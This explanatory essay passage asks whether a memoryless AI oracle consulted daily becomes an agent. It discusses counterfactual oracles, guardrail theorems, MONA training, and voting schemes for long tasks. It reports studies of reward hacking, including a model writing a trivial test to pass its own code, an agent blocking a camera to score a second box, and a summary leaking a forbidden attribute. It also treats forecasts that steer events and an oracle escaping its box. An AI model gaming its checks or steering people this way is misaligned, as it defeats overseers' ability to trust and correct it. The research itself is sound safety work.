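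In the thread on the 2025 proposal, one participant offered a sensible way to think about that drawback by arranging training methods on a spectrum. At the top is a system trained for years on a company's stock price, acting many times a second, which would almost certainly be a powerful agent if it were competent at all. Today's reinforcement learning for language models is many steps down, and training based only on the output is at the bottom. Someone replied that they accepted the spectrum, but that if agency is useful, a system at the bottom may need much more computing power to reach the same ability, and that extra computing power may itself bring more agency. Nobody in the exchange claimed to know the net effect.

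### Predictions that change what they predict

Truth doesn't always settle what the oracle should answer, although the discussion so far has assumed it does. Suppose a supplier asks the oracle how likely the bakery is to fail by spring, and every other supplier reads the reply. If the oracle says 90 per cent, they all demand cash in advance and the bakery fails nine times out of ten. If it says 10 per cent, they extend credit and the bakery fails one time in ten. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle should give, yet the choice greatly affects whether the bakery survives. The defender of oracles in the thread set this case aside in a footnote, but it deserves more attention because the oracle could steer events without saying anything false.

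Armstrong's counterfactual oracle was designed for this problem. In the version that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe, a chance event $E$ occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits, compares the answer with what happened and pays a reward. On all other occasions people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. If $F$ is the quantity to be forecast and $o$ the answer, the reward is

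$$R = I_E\, S(F,o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a scoring rule that pays best, on average, for stating the true expected value. The most profitable answer is $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads the forecast. The real world decides the score, but only on occasions when the answer couldn't have influenced it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would make 6 with the forecast hidden, the trained oracle forecasts 6. Publishing that forecast raises the profit to $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$, so the forecast is too low. A published forecast of 10.5 would be correct,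 since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. In the experiment, the error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but stayed above zero on published ones. The design makes published forecasts somewhat less accurate, but the oracle gains nothing by using them to influence the outcome.

Armstrong and O'Rourke modelled the oracle as a reward-maximiser that would escape from its box if escaping increased its reward. Under the counterfactual design, that system is still an agent, but it has no reason to use its answers as actions.

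The design also suits forecasts better than advice. Their own example, "will this medical treatment work", gets a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment on the occasions when the answer is hidden. The baker's "what next?" has the same difficulty, because somebody would have to carry out the hidden answer or there would be nothing to score.

Using several oracles causes further problems. If the first oracle's answer is hidden and people ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer is a forecast of a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the question again. The critic who raised the chess example thinks counterfactual questions basically stop working once systems collude. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* is more favourable. It holds that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ones that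 forecast the actual world, depending on the counterfactual, how the model represents it and how oracles interact. It also concludes that myopia is quite likely necessary, and that the ideal oracle, which ignores every effect of its own predictions, is unlikely to arise by default. Nobody knows how to structure training to make such an oracle more likely.

LawZero borrows the counterfactual idea for training. As Fornasiere and colleagues explain it, training only ever asks questions of the form "if you were to output $q$, how likely would $y$ be?", for various values of $q$. They call accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem. When it is time to release a forecast, the scaffold looks for a value that agrees with its own effects:

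$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \operatorname{do}(\text{release } q)\big)$$

For the failing bakery, 10 per cent and 90 per cent both satisfy this. The scaffold picks between them by a published rule, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. The answer to the suppliers' question therefore does serve a purpose, but that purpose is written in the code.

Bengio and colleagues use a toy example to examine whether consequence-invariance can stop the predictor itself from steering in such cases. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published chance of a rise becomes the real chance, within limits of 25 and 75 per cent. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct. A predictor could forecast correctly at every step and still move the number towards 10, by forecasting a probable rise whenever the number is below 10 and a probable fall whenever it is above.

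In this setting, a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat the number line and its mirror image alike. If it forecasts a 75 per cent chance of a rise at 5, it must forecast a 25 per cent chance at −5. To steer to 10 from everywhere, it would have to forecast a probable rise at both points, which the symmetry rules out. But it can still steer to 0, because forecasting falls at 5 and rises at −5 is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They also say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, but they don't analyse this.

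The example is more informative than saying that an oracle "just tells the truth", because it shows which kind of steering the condition excludes and one kind that it allows. But Bengio and colleagues prove the symmetry only for the ideal posterior. They also require the training process to respect it, but a partly trained predictor will almost certainly break it by making lopsided errors.

### What the safety argument assumes and what it leaves out

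Those errors are the subject of their main theorem. Call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of some chosen harm by more than a set limit. Bengio and colleagues bound the chance that training produces one:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

All the predictors that random initialisation could produce can be sorted into groups with similar training error. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the share within a group. If dangerous predictors are rare and training doesn't make them much more common, the product $R_{\text{shell}} C_{\text{bad}}$ is small.

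The proof is only a few lines long, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether the two numbers are small. The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In the example given, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm requires it to wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$.

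Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't assume mistakes are independent, so the argument should be tested against correlated mistakes. A single false belief, such as that flattery never harms anybody, could lead a predictor to make all 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a hundred holds that belief, then one in a hundred could make them all. Bengio and colleagues would expect such an error to make the predictor fit the training data worse, which seems plausible for flattery but less so for subjects with little data. They acknowledge that nobody has yet formally established that dangerous predictors are rare in specific scenarios. They think $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because consequence-invariance means training has no direct signal pointing towards those predictors, though accidental signals remain possible.

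The critic who raised the chess example also suggested that a very capable system could choose among several world models that all fit the data, each with its own consistent set of answers, without anyone being able to tell. An ideal oracle would have no such choice, because the posterior is unique and averages over rival theories instead of picking one. For an oracle that only approximates the posterior, the worry is part of the question of how rare dangerous errors are.

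The theorem also assumes that the ideal predictor is safe over a whole course of deployment, which matters a great deal for the loop. Bengio and colleagues say that approving each answer separately doesn't guarantee this, because many acceptable answers could add up to a large effect. The baker asks on 3,650 mornings. If each answer raised the log-odds of some harm by 0.002, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would pass every one. If the increases added up, the total would be 7.3, which would multiply the odds by about 1,500 and turn a one-in-a-million risk into roughly one in 700. A designer could give the whole series a risk budget, but Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work.

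The argument covers only misalignment that arises in the predictor itself. It doesn't cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm, agentic scaffolds built on top of it, or several predictors that interact. Bengio and colleagues add that a system containing the predictor may be agentic even if the predictor is not.

### Rebuilding an agent from honest answers

The 2025 proposal had already described how that could happen. A bad actor could turn the non-agentic AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal and continuously feeding back the observations that follow each action. The baker does the same thing every morning, without the bad intentions. So the people who have worked hardest on a non-agentic oracle agree with their opponents that the loop can become an agent, and they treat this as a problem for guardrails, security and law.

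Commercial pressure also favors building agents. Bengio told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he had focused on presenting non-agentic predictors as safe oracles, but that people are demanding and building agents with goals.

Restricting the questions has limited effect, because a user can still choose what to do by comparing factual answers. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version of the system could accept only factual queries and refuse questions about how agents behave, with another copy filtering out harmful requests. The baker then couldn't ask what an expert retailer would do in her place, but she could ask how likely she is to own ten shops by 2030 if she takes the corner site, and ask the same about the market site and the old dairy. If the answers are 30, 18 and 22 per cent, she takes the corner site, and next month she uses the same method to choose ovens.

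Nothing in the exchange makes the predictor an agent. It would have given the same three numbers if she had planned to pick the lowest. If LawZero's training works, she has good reason to believe that no person or process tuned the numbers to influence her. But her business still follows the numbers, because she compares them and acts on the highest.

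## The view that the person remains the planner

On a third view of the loop, the person is normally the one planning. The baker is planning when she asks how likely each site is to lead to ten shops, compares the answers and signs for the best one. The oracle gives her better information, but the two together behave like an agent only because she was an agent before she had an oracle.

Swapping the parts supports this view. If she switches to a rival company's equally good oracle, she will still be aiming for forty shops. If she gives her oracle to her sister, who wants one shop and to be home by three, it will help build a very different business.

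But a taxi passenger also supplies the destination, and nobody would say that she planned the route. So the person has to supply the foresight as well as the aim. Suppose the oracle suggests a few steps each morning and the baker takes the one that she expects to help most:

$$u_t=\arg\max_{a\in A_t}\hat V(s_t,a)$$

Here $A_t$ contains the oracle's suggestions and any ideas of her own, and $\hat V(s_t,a)$ is her estimate of how well things will go if she takes step $a$ in situation $s_t$. The oracle can add steps she would never have thought of, and its explanations can change her estimates. But if she can't see the point of a step, she gives it a low estimate and doesn't take it, however good it is. Over ten years, the loop can therefore follow only strategies in which each step made sense to her at the time, which excludes any scheme, brilliant or disastrous, that depends on steps no person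 would see the reason for.

The argument applies to a directing human, who decides whether to take the oracle's step. A passive executor takes the step whatever she thinks of it, so her own estimate has no effect in the formula. Even a directing human might approve a short answer without seeing the plan behind it.

### Proposals that leave the foresight to people

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, written in 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an AI agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts his ratings. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had hours to think, a team of assistants and powerful computers.

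If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best moves. Christiano accepts that whichever of the two is less able therefore limits the quality of the decisions. All the foresight also has to come from Hugh's ratings. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. To prevent this, Hugh has to rate crossing a bridge that will collapse as a disaster and avoiding a safe one as a small mistake.

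Christiano also suggests a way around the limit. Hugh could rate Arthur's small internal decisions, such as which lines of play to explore, instead of the final move. A system built from many approved small decisions could then make choices too subtle for Hugh to understand, which Christiano counts as an advantage. This is awkward for the view that the person remains the planner, because Hugh would understand each small decision but not the plan they produce.

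In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler divides the work of a large project, such as building a factory or developing a drug, among many systems. Some AI models propose plans, others criticise them, and separate agents with fixed budgets and deadlines carry out the chosen steps. People set the goals, choose among the plans with the critics' help, and revise the chosen plan as results come in. Drexler says that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of the AI roles. His model only partly supports the view that the person remains the planner, because people direct the work and choose the plans but leave it to AI to work them out.

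A proposal called cyborgism keeps people much closer to the work. Its supporters wanted to speed up alignment research with language models trained only to continue text, which they regarded as having no aims of their own. Their main example is a program called Loom, which shows many continuations of a text as a branching tree. The person cuts off some branches and extends others. If she picks one of twelve continuations a hundred times, she has chosen among about $10^{108}$ possible texts without writing a word. Only her choices steer the text, and although each has a small effect, they all move it in the direction she wants.

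Supporters of cyborgism distrust oracles, which they think need nearly the same abilities as agents and so are about as risky to develop. They would rather the baker explored twenty half-formed ideas than asked for the best next step. They also admit that it would be tempting to train a system to make her choices for her, since a record of all her choices would be excellent data. One critic objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person who has become part of a cyborg is still in control of it. The objection applies to the bakery too, since the baker could keep choosing every morning while the oracle's explanations slowly changed what she thought was worth choosing.

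### Building the division of labour into training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turn the idea into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward but that the designers would not want if they understood it. MONA is meant to prevent hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

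Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises the reward for the present action plus the expected rewards for everything that follows:

$$\pi(s_t)=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big(r(s_t,\pi(s_t))+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

The reward is $r$, the last step is $T$, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Myopic training drops the sum:

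$$\pi(s_t)=\arg\max_{\pi}\; r(s_t,\pi(s_t))$$

MONA then adds non-myopic approval from an overseer:

$$\pi(s_t)=\arg\max_{\pi}\big(r^{I}(s_t,\pi(s_t))+r^{A}(s_t,\pi(s_t))\big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, a forecast of later usefulness that the overseer gives before seeing any results.

Suppose someone trains an AI system to run a bakery and rewards it for recorded profit. The experienced retailer acts as overseer, $\gamma$ is 1, and the system can take one of three first steps.

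| First step | Reward now | Later recorded reward | Approval | Ordinary total | One-step total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell yesterday's bread cheaply | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Train an apprentice | −1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Adopt a ledger that hides unpaid bills | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training favours the crooked ledger, because hidden bills will later look like profit. One-step training favours the cheap bread, and MONA favours the apprentice. Under MONA, the ledger gets no reward if the retailer sees no particular benefit in it, even if she doesn't realise what it is for.

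In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call these two sources of foresight "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". With the first, training itself identifies which early actions lead to high rewards later, and it can find routes that no human would have recognised. With the second, a person has to predict that an action will be useful before the system gets any reward for it. That prediction plays the same role as the baker's $\hat V$, but in training rather than in daily use.

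A system guided by a person's foresight can still make better decisions than that person would. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value an expert would get by taking over after each action, then MONA's policy earns at least as much as the expert in every situation. At each step, the policy picks the action that would be best if the expert did the rest. The proof requires exactly correct approval, which no real retailer could supply.

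### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Farquhar and colleagues also ask what each kind of training gives a system an incentive to control. They define a system as having an incentive to control something if it could earn more reward by controlling that thing directly. In their diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and the incentive exists when a path runs from the system's action, through the thing in question, to a reward that counts in the objective.

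Under ordinary training, an action affects the present state and, through it, every later state, and each state affects a reward that counts towards the objective. By Theorem 3.1, the system therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward from the present step to the end of the episode. A MONA system has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. Its action still affects later states, but the rewards there don't count towards the objective for that action, so no path from the action to the objective passes through those states.

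In the bakery, training gives the system no reason to adopt the ledger today because of what it can hide in March. But like any training on the retailer's approval, it can still reward the system for misleading her. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent one-step reward hacking, and they hope designers can choose steps small enough for a person to judge.

The theorem is about what training rewards, which may differ from what the finished system does. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways the method could fail. The steps of a harmful strategy might each happen to look best to people. Or a system that had acquired some goal by accident might reason about its own future and take a step that commits it to pursuing that goal. Training wouldn't encourage the second failure, but it wouldn't rule it out.

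### A system that writes its own tests

In the most realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write the tests that its own code would be judged by. They gave it a short programming problem and asked it to write ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. It then wrote a program to solve the problem. They trained it on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, which left room for improvement through training.

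A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but didn't check whether they covered the difficult cases. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. Farquhar and colleagues treated the score for the tests as the approval, since tests matter only for what they lead to. Both training methods used the same scores and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the program's later success.

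After about 500 training steps, the ordinary system was cheating openly. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned whatever list it received. The test was correct, so the system earned full marks, and leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, which added 0.016 to its reward. Later in training, the ordinary system settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. For the same problem, the MONA system wrote a program that sorted the list.

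Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary system scored higher on the reward measured in training, but the MONA system did better on high-quality tests not used in training. Both systems had tried writing easy tests during training. MONA didn't reinforce this, because an easy test scored no higher than a demanding one at the step where the model wrote it.

This supports the view in one important respect, because the cheating didn't develop even though the overseer knew nothing about coverage and never detected the cheating. However, the experiment has only two steps, and the model could still cheat in one step by writing a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. It sometimes did so, although the penalty for long code made this a poor strategy.

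### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer strategies in a toy world based on an earlier one by Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves on a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in its bottom left corner. A camera looks along the bottom row and ends the episode when it detects a box going into the hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in, loses 0.01 for every move, and can make at most 50 moves.

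The designers want the system to push one box into the hole. But if it first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole. If the honest route took ten moves and the dishonest one took twenty, the system would earn 0.9 for the honest route and 1.8 for the dishonest one.

The grid is small enough for a computer to find the best action in every position for an agent that looks any chosen number of moves ahead. To calculate the approval, Farquhar and colleagues first found an ideal policy under a different reward, which gave 1 for the first box and subtracted 1 for the second. They then scored each position by how well that policy would do from there.

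With this approval, an agent that looked only one move ahead pushed in a single box. Agents with longer horizons blocked the camera more often. Random errors in the approval made the one-move agent less reliable, but even with large errors, some longer horizon gave good performance without cheating. Without any approval, agents needed a longer horizon to finish the task, so the short horizon prevented the cheating and the approval made it possible to do the task while looking only one move ahead. When blocking the camera took up to three boxes, agents could look further ahead without cheating, because the cheat took longer.

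Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a neural network that learned by trial and error. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their published data. The ordinary system cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent, while the MONA system never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. MONA does more than keep a system from discovering the trick, because when Farquhar and colleagues started it from a network that always blocked the camera, the network unlearned the habit in about the time it took to learn the task from scratch.

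The approval in this experiment came from a policy that already encoded the right behaviour. The grid is therefore a clean test of the incentive, but it doesn't show whether a person could give approval with the same foresight on a problem she can't solve herself.

### What happens when results decide the approval

In a third experiment, a language model had to summarise a loan application and then decide on it from the summary alone, without using the applicant's nationality. The model given ordinary training conveyed the nationality through the tone of the summary, while the model trained with MONA did not. Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of the approval. A frozen model, one that had stopped learning, read each summary and made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary.

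The system again learned the forbidden strategy of writing summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the decision that scored best, even though training still optimised one step at a time. The diagram behind Theorem 3.1 shows that once approval depends on what happens later, the action affects later events, which in turn affect the reward for the current step. The objective has the same form, but its foresight no longer comes from anyone's judgement.

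Farquhar and colleagues rank ways for an overseer to decide which steps to approve, roughly from safest to riskiest. In the safest, she imagines finishing the job herself and approves steps that would help her do it. In the next, she predicts how useful a step will be if the system continues the job, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases. She could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but traders might predict a high score without revealing that it would come from cheating. Basing approval on simulated outcomes is riskier still. In the riskiest, she waits for the real result and rewards the step accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

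The baker can therefore judge every step and still stop being the source of foresight, depending on how she or the company chooses the oracle. Suppose she tries five oracles each year and keeps the most profitable one, the kind of selection that consequence-invariant training rules out. She may understand each answer, but she is selecting oracles for effects she didn't predict. One of them might have won because it recommended the ledger. Ten such choices in ten years are weak selection. A company that updated its oracle every night on the profits of a million bakeries would select much more strongly, and it could end up with advice that raises recorded profits in ways that neither the company nor its customers understand.

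Her approval of an action can draw on past results, but it must not depend on the outcome of that action. If a discount failed in spring, she can rate the next one lower. In practice, the two influences may be hard to separate. Suppose she notices that a certain kind of advice tends to work, and begins to rate it highly without ever finding out why it works. If the oracle then learns from her ratings, it is learning from outcomes through her, with a delay of a few months.

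A similar problem is that nobody can rate millions of training steps by hand. Heath therefore replaced the ideal approval in the grid with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour or to the cheat, and the difference between their estimates served as the reward. In the best run the system never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat. The result shows that a usable substitute for the overseer is hard to build, but it provides very little evidence about whether such a substitute would be safe.

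### Move 37 and the cost of staying understandable

In 2016 the program AlphaGo played the Go master Lee Sedol. Top players thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder, but after the game they recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because no overseer would have foreseen its benefits and approved it for them.

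Players did come to understand the move, but by then they had seen the rest of the game. An overseer who waits that long is judging by the outcome. That would do no harm in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. In a bakery, recorded profit is a flawed measure of what the owner wants, so a baffling step that leads to high profit could be either a brilliant business decision or a way to hide losses in a second ledger.

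Christiano described the same choice to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In his example, an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up many things the AI could do for them.

Explanations reduce this drawback. Recognising a good plan is usually easier than inventing one, so the limit is what the person can come to understand, which may be far more than she could think of alone. MONA allows the system to argue for an action before the overseer rates it, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make one-step reward hacking more likely.

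Nobody knows how much the limit reduces performance in ordinary life. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, which they thought were too weak and too easy to correct to justify the loss. They intended it for stronger future systems, whose mistakes people might not be able to detect. A baker who insists on understanding every step may lose very little, because most of what makes a bakery grow is easy to understand. Someone who did the same in drug design or financial trading might lose a great deal, and a competitor who didn't insist on it would have an advantage.

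### Where the comparison with the loop fails

MONA is a way of training a system, while the loop is a way of using one that has already been trained. In MONA, the overseer's judgement shapes the system during training, and nobody has to approve its actions afterwards. A system trained this way could run a bakery by itself, taking thousands of actions a day. The experiments show that a system can act over many steps without having learned certain long strategies, but they don't show that putting a person between those steps makes a system safe.

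The baker usually judges an answer after the oracle has been trained, so rejecting it doesn't change what the oracle has learned unless someone trains on her rejection. Not every myopic oracle learns from non-myopic approval, either. One trained to give accurate answers may have learned strategies that no overseer approved. If she asks which step would most improve her chance of forty shops, the accurate answer may be a step that makes no sense to her. Theorem 3.1 doesn't protect her in that case, so the strategy stays out of the loop only if she declines to follow it.

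## Whether many short answers add up to a strategy

The argument for treating the oracle and the person as one agent assumes that ten years of short answers can produce forty shops. Even if the oracle gave her good advice every morning, she might still have only one shop after 3,650 unrelated improvements.

The steps might not connect, because the oracle remembers nothing from one morning to the next. Even if they connect, they might still fail, because a small chance of error each morning adds up to a large one over ten years.

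### Notes as memory

Suppose the baker keeps a notebook. Write $n_t$ for its contents on morning $t$ and $o_t$ for whatever has happened since the day before. Her question includes both, and the oracle returns a next step and a new version of the notes:

$$(a_t,\,n_{t+1}) = O(n_t,\,o_t)$$

The oracle is in the same state every morning, but its input differs because the notebook has changed. This can continue for any number of mornings, provided the notes contain enough information that the best next step given the notes and today's news is the same as the best next step given everything that has happened. For a decision about a loan, the note "corner site: rent doubles in year three" may be enough, but "corner site: done" is not.

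Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, considers a program in the baker's place. The program keeps full records and queries a memoryless oracle, which draws its answer to a given query from the same probability distribution every time. After each answer, the program either stops or writes another query, which can include any or all of the record. Wang compares this arrangement with an agentic oracle, which may keep a hidden state between queries, break a goal into parts, and change files or databases by itself. Given a complete description of the agentic oracle as a program that calls the memoryless one, the record-keeping program can run that program itself. Wang proves that it then produces every course of events with the same probability as the agentic oracle would.

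So the oracle's lack of memory is no barrier in principle. But somebody had to write the program that specifies what to ask, when to ask it and what to write down, and that program already contains the method for reaching the goal. Wang also calls the condition strong and often unrealistic, because commercial systems rely on private tools and memory stores that outsiders can't access.

Resending all the notes with every question also adds up to a lot of text. If the baker adds fifty words a day and pastes in the whole notebook each time, her last question is 182,500 words long, and the oracle reads about 333 million words over the ten years. A 500-word summary, rewritten each morning, brings the total below two million. But someone has to decide what to leave out, and may cut a remark about the neighbour's drains in March that turns out to matter in October.

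The person also decides when to ask again. If a supplier's offer arrives on Tuesday and expires on Wednesday, but she doesn't ask her next question until Friday, the oracle can't advise her on the offer in time.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose each step is right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the process. The chance of getting through $t$ steps is then $p^t$. At 99 per cent reliability, 100 steps succeed 37 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004 per cent of the time.

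The same formula also has a hopeful side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it round to find the number of steps $H$ at which the chance of success falls to $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With 99 per cent reliability at each step, a 69-step task has an even chance of success. With 99.9 per cent, a 693-step task does. The improvement is less than one percentage point and would hardly show on a test of single questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

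The baker can also ask the same question several times. If she takes the majority of three independent answers, she goes wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. With an error rate of $e = 0.01$, this happens with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 \approx 0.0003$$

The error per step falls to about 0.03 per cent, and 1,000 steps succeed about 74 per cent of the time. A stricter rule is to keep asking until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes. If the right answer competes with one wrong answer, the chance that the wrong one wins is

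$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}}$$

The effect of a larger lead is dramatic, even though each answer is still only 99 per cent reliable.

| Rule for choosing each step | Chance of a wrong step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1% | 0.004% | practically none |
| Majority of three | 0.03% | 74% | practically none |
| Lead of three votes | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 36% |
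| Lead of four votes | 0.000001% | 99.999% | 99% |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the lead in votes an answer needs at each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each vote is right 99 per cent of the time, a process a thousand times longer needs a lead only one or two votes larger.

These figures are too gloomy for the baker in one way, because she can recover from most mistakes by reporting them. Wang separates harmless failures from what he calls goal loss, an action after which the goal can no longer be reached. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $a$, changes nothing with probability $b$, and causes goal loss with probability $c$. She can repeat the harmless failures, so her chance of getting through $n$ steps is

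$$\left(\frac{a}{a+c}\right)^{n}$$

With $a$ at 70 per cent, $b$ at 29 and $c$ at 1, she gets through 100 steps only 24 per cent of the time. If $c$ falls to 0.01 per cent and $b$ makes up the difference, she succeeds nearly 99 per cent of the time. Advice that fails harmlessly three times in ten delays her by some weeks, but she will probably lose the business if each answer has a one in a hundred chance of leading her to sign a ruinous guarantee. As Wang points out, asking more questions can't repair an irreversible mistake.

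### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tried the voting rule on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks need at least $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution at once usually failed beyond five or six disks.

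In the new system, each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, produced a single move. The model received the rules, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program then passed these on to a fresh call. For each move, the program collected answers until one led by three votes. It discarded any answer that ran beyond 750 tokens (word fragments) or broke the required format, because the model's output tended to be long or malformed when its reasoning had gone wrong. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

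This is the clearest evidence that answers without memory can combine into a very long process. Each call's only record of the others was one position and one move, and the program between the calls performed only simple operations.

But the researchers supplied the strategy. Every prompt contained the same rule: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise unless it was the last disk moved, in which case make the only legal move of another disk. Anyone who follows this rule will solve the puzzle without thinking more than one move ahead. Meyerson and colleagues say they set out to test execution, which follows strategies, and not insight, which produces them. They also report that language models suggest this rule more often than any other when they aren't given one. So the model could perhaps have supplied the strategy too, although the puzzle is famous and its solution has long been in textbooks.

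The errors were close enough to independent for voting to work. When the researchers ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The wrong answers shown for that move all treated the wrong end of a list as the top of the peg, so they had disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2.

### When the votes agree on a wrong answer

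Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If an oracle gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right only 35 per cent of the time, and asking until one answer leads by three votes gives the right answer only 23 per cent of the time. An oracle can have high average accuracy and still fail at steps like this. One that is always right on 990 steps and always wrong on the other ten is 99 per cent accurate, yet it never completes the process, however many times the baker asks.

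Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a similar result in the puzzle Checkers Jumping. Two blocks of $n$ pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. Again the prompt gave the winning strategy and each call made one move. With 11 pieces a side, or 143 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded 14 per cent of the time when each move came from a single answer, and 76 per cent when a move needed a lead of three votes. With 13 pieces a side, or 195 moves, voting failed in all 50 runs. The model got most moves right nearly every time. It got a few wrong more than half the time, and on those, extra votes only reinforced the wrong answer.

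With the same voting rule, one model therefore completed a million moves of one puzzle, while another couldn't complete 195 moves of a different one. The number of steps is a rather poor guide to how hard a process is to complete, because one step that the oracle reliably gets wrong matters more than a million that it usually gets right.

As a remedy, Pushkin and Abbé had the model look further ahead when its answers differed. The model wrote out eight moves at a time, starting from the present position and from the one before, and the program took a vote on the move that these continuations implied. The success rate with 13 pieces a side rose from zero to 76 per cent. A wrong move can lead to an inconsistency a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. But if all the first answers are the same, the program accepts the move without looking ahead, so an error that the model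 makes every time still gets through.

Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models stumbled on largely different moves, so the baker may learn more by asking two companies' oracles once each than by asking one oracle twice.

The answers she gets are also harder to compare than puzzle answers, which either match or don't. If she asks "what next?" three times, she may be told to lease the corner site, to wait for news of the tram line, and to lease the corner site with a break clause. It isn't obvious whether that is a two-to-one vote or a three-way tie. She also can't check the winning answer, since she may not find out for six years whether the site was a good choice. Meanwhile, the lease is in her notes, and every later answer is based on it.

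### What old mistakes do to new answers

Sinha and colleagues studied what happens when such mistakes stay in the record. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers supplied both the words and the dictionary, so the model needed no plan or outside knowledge.

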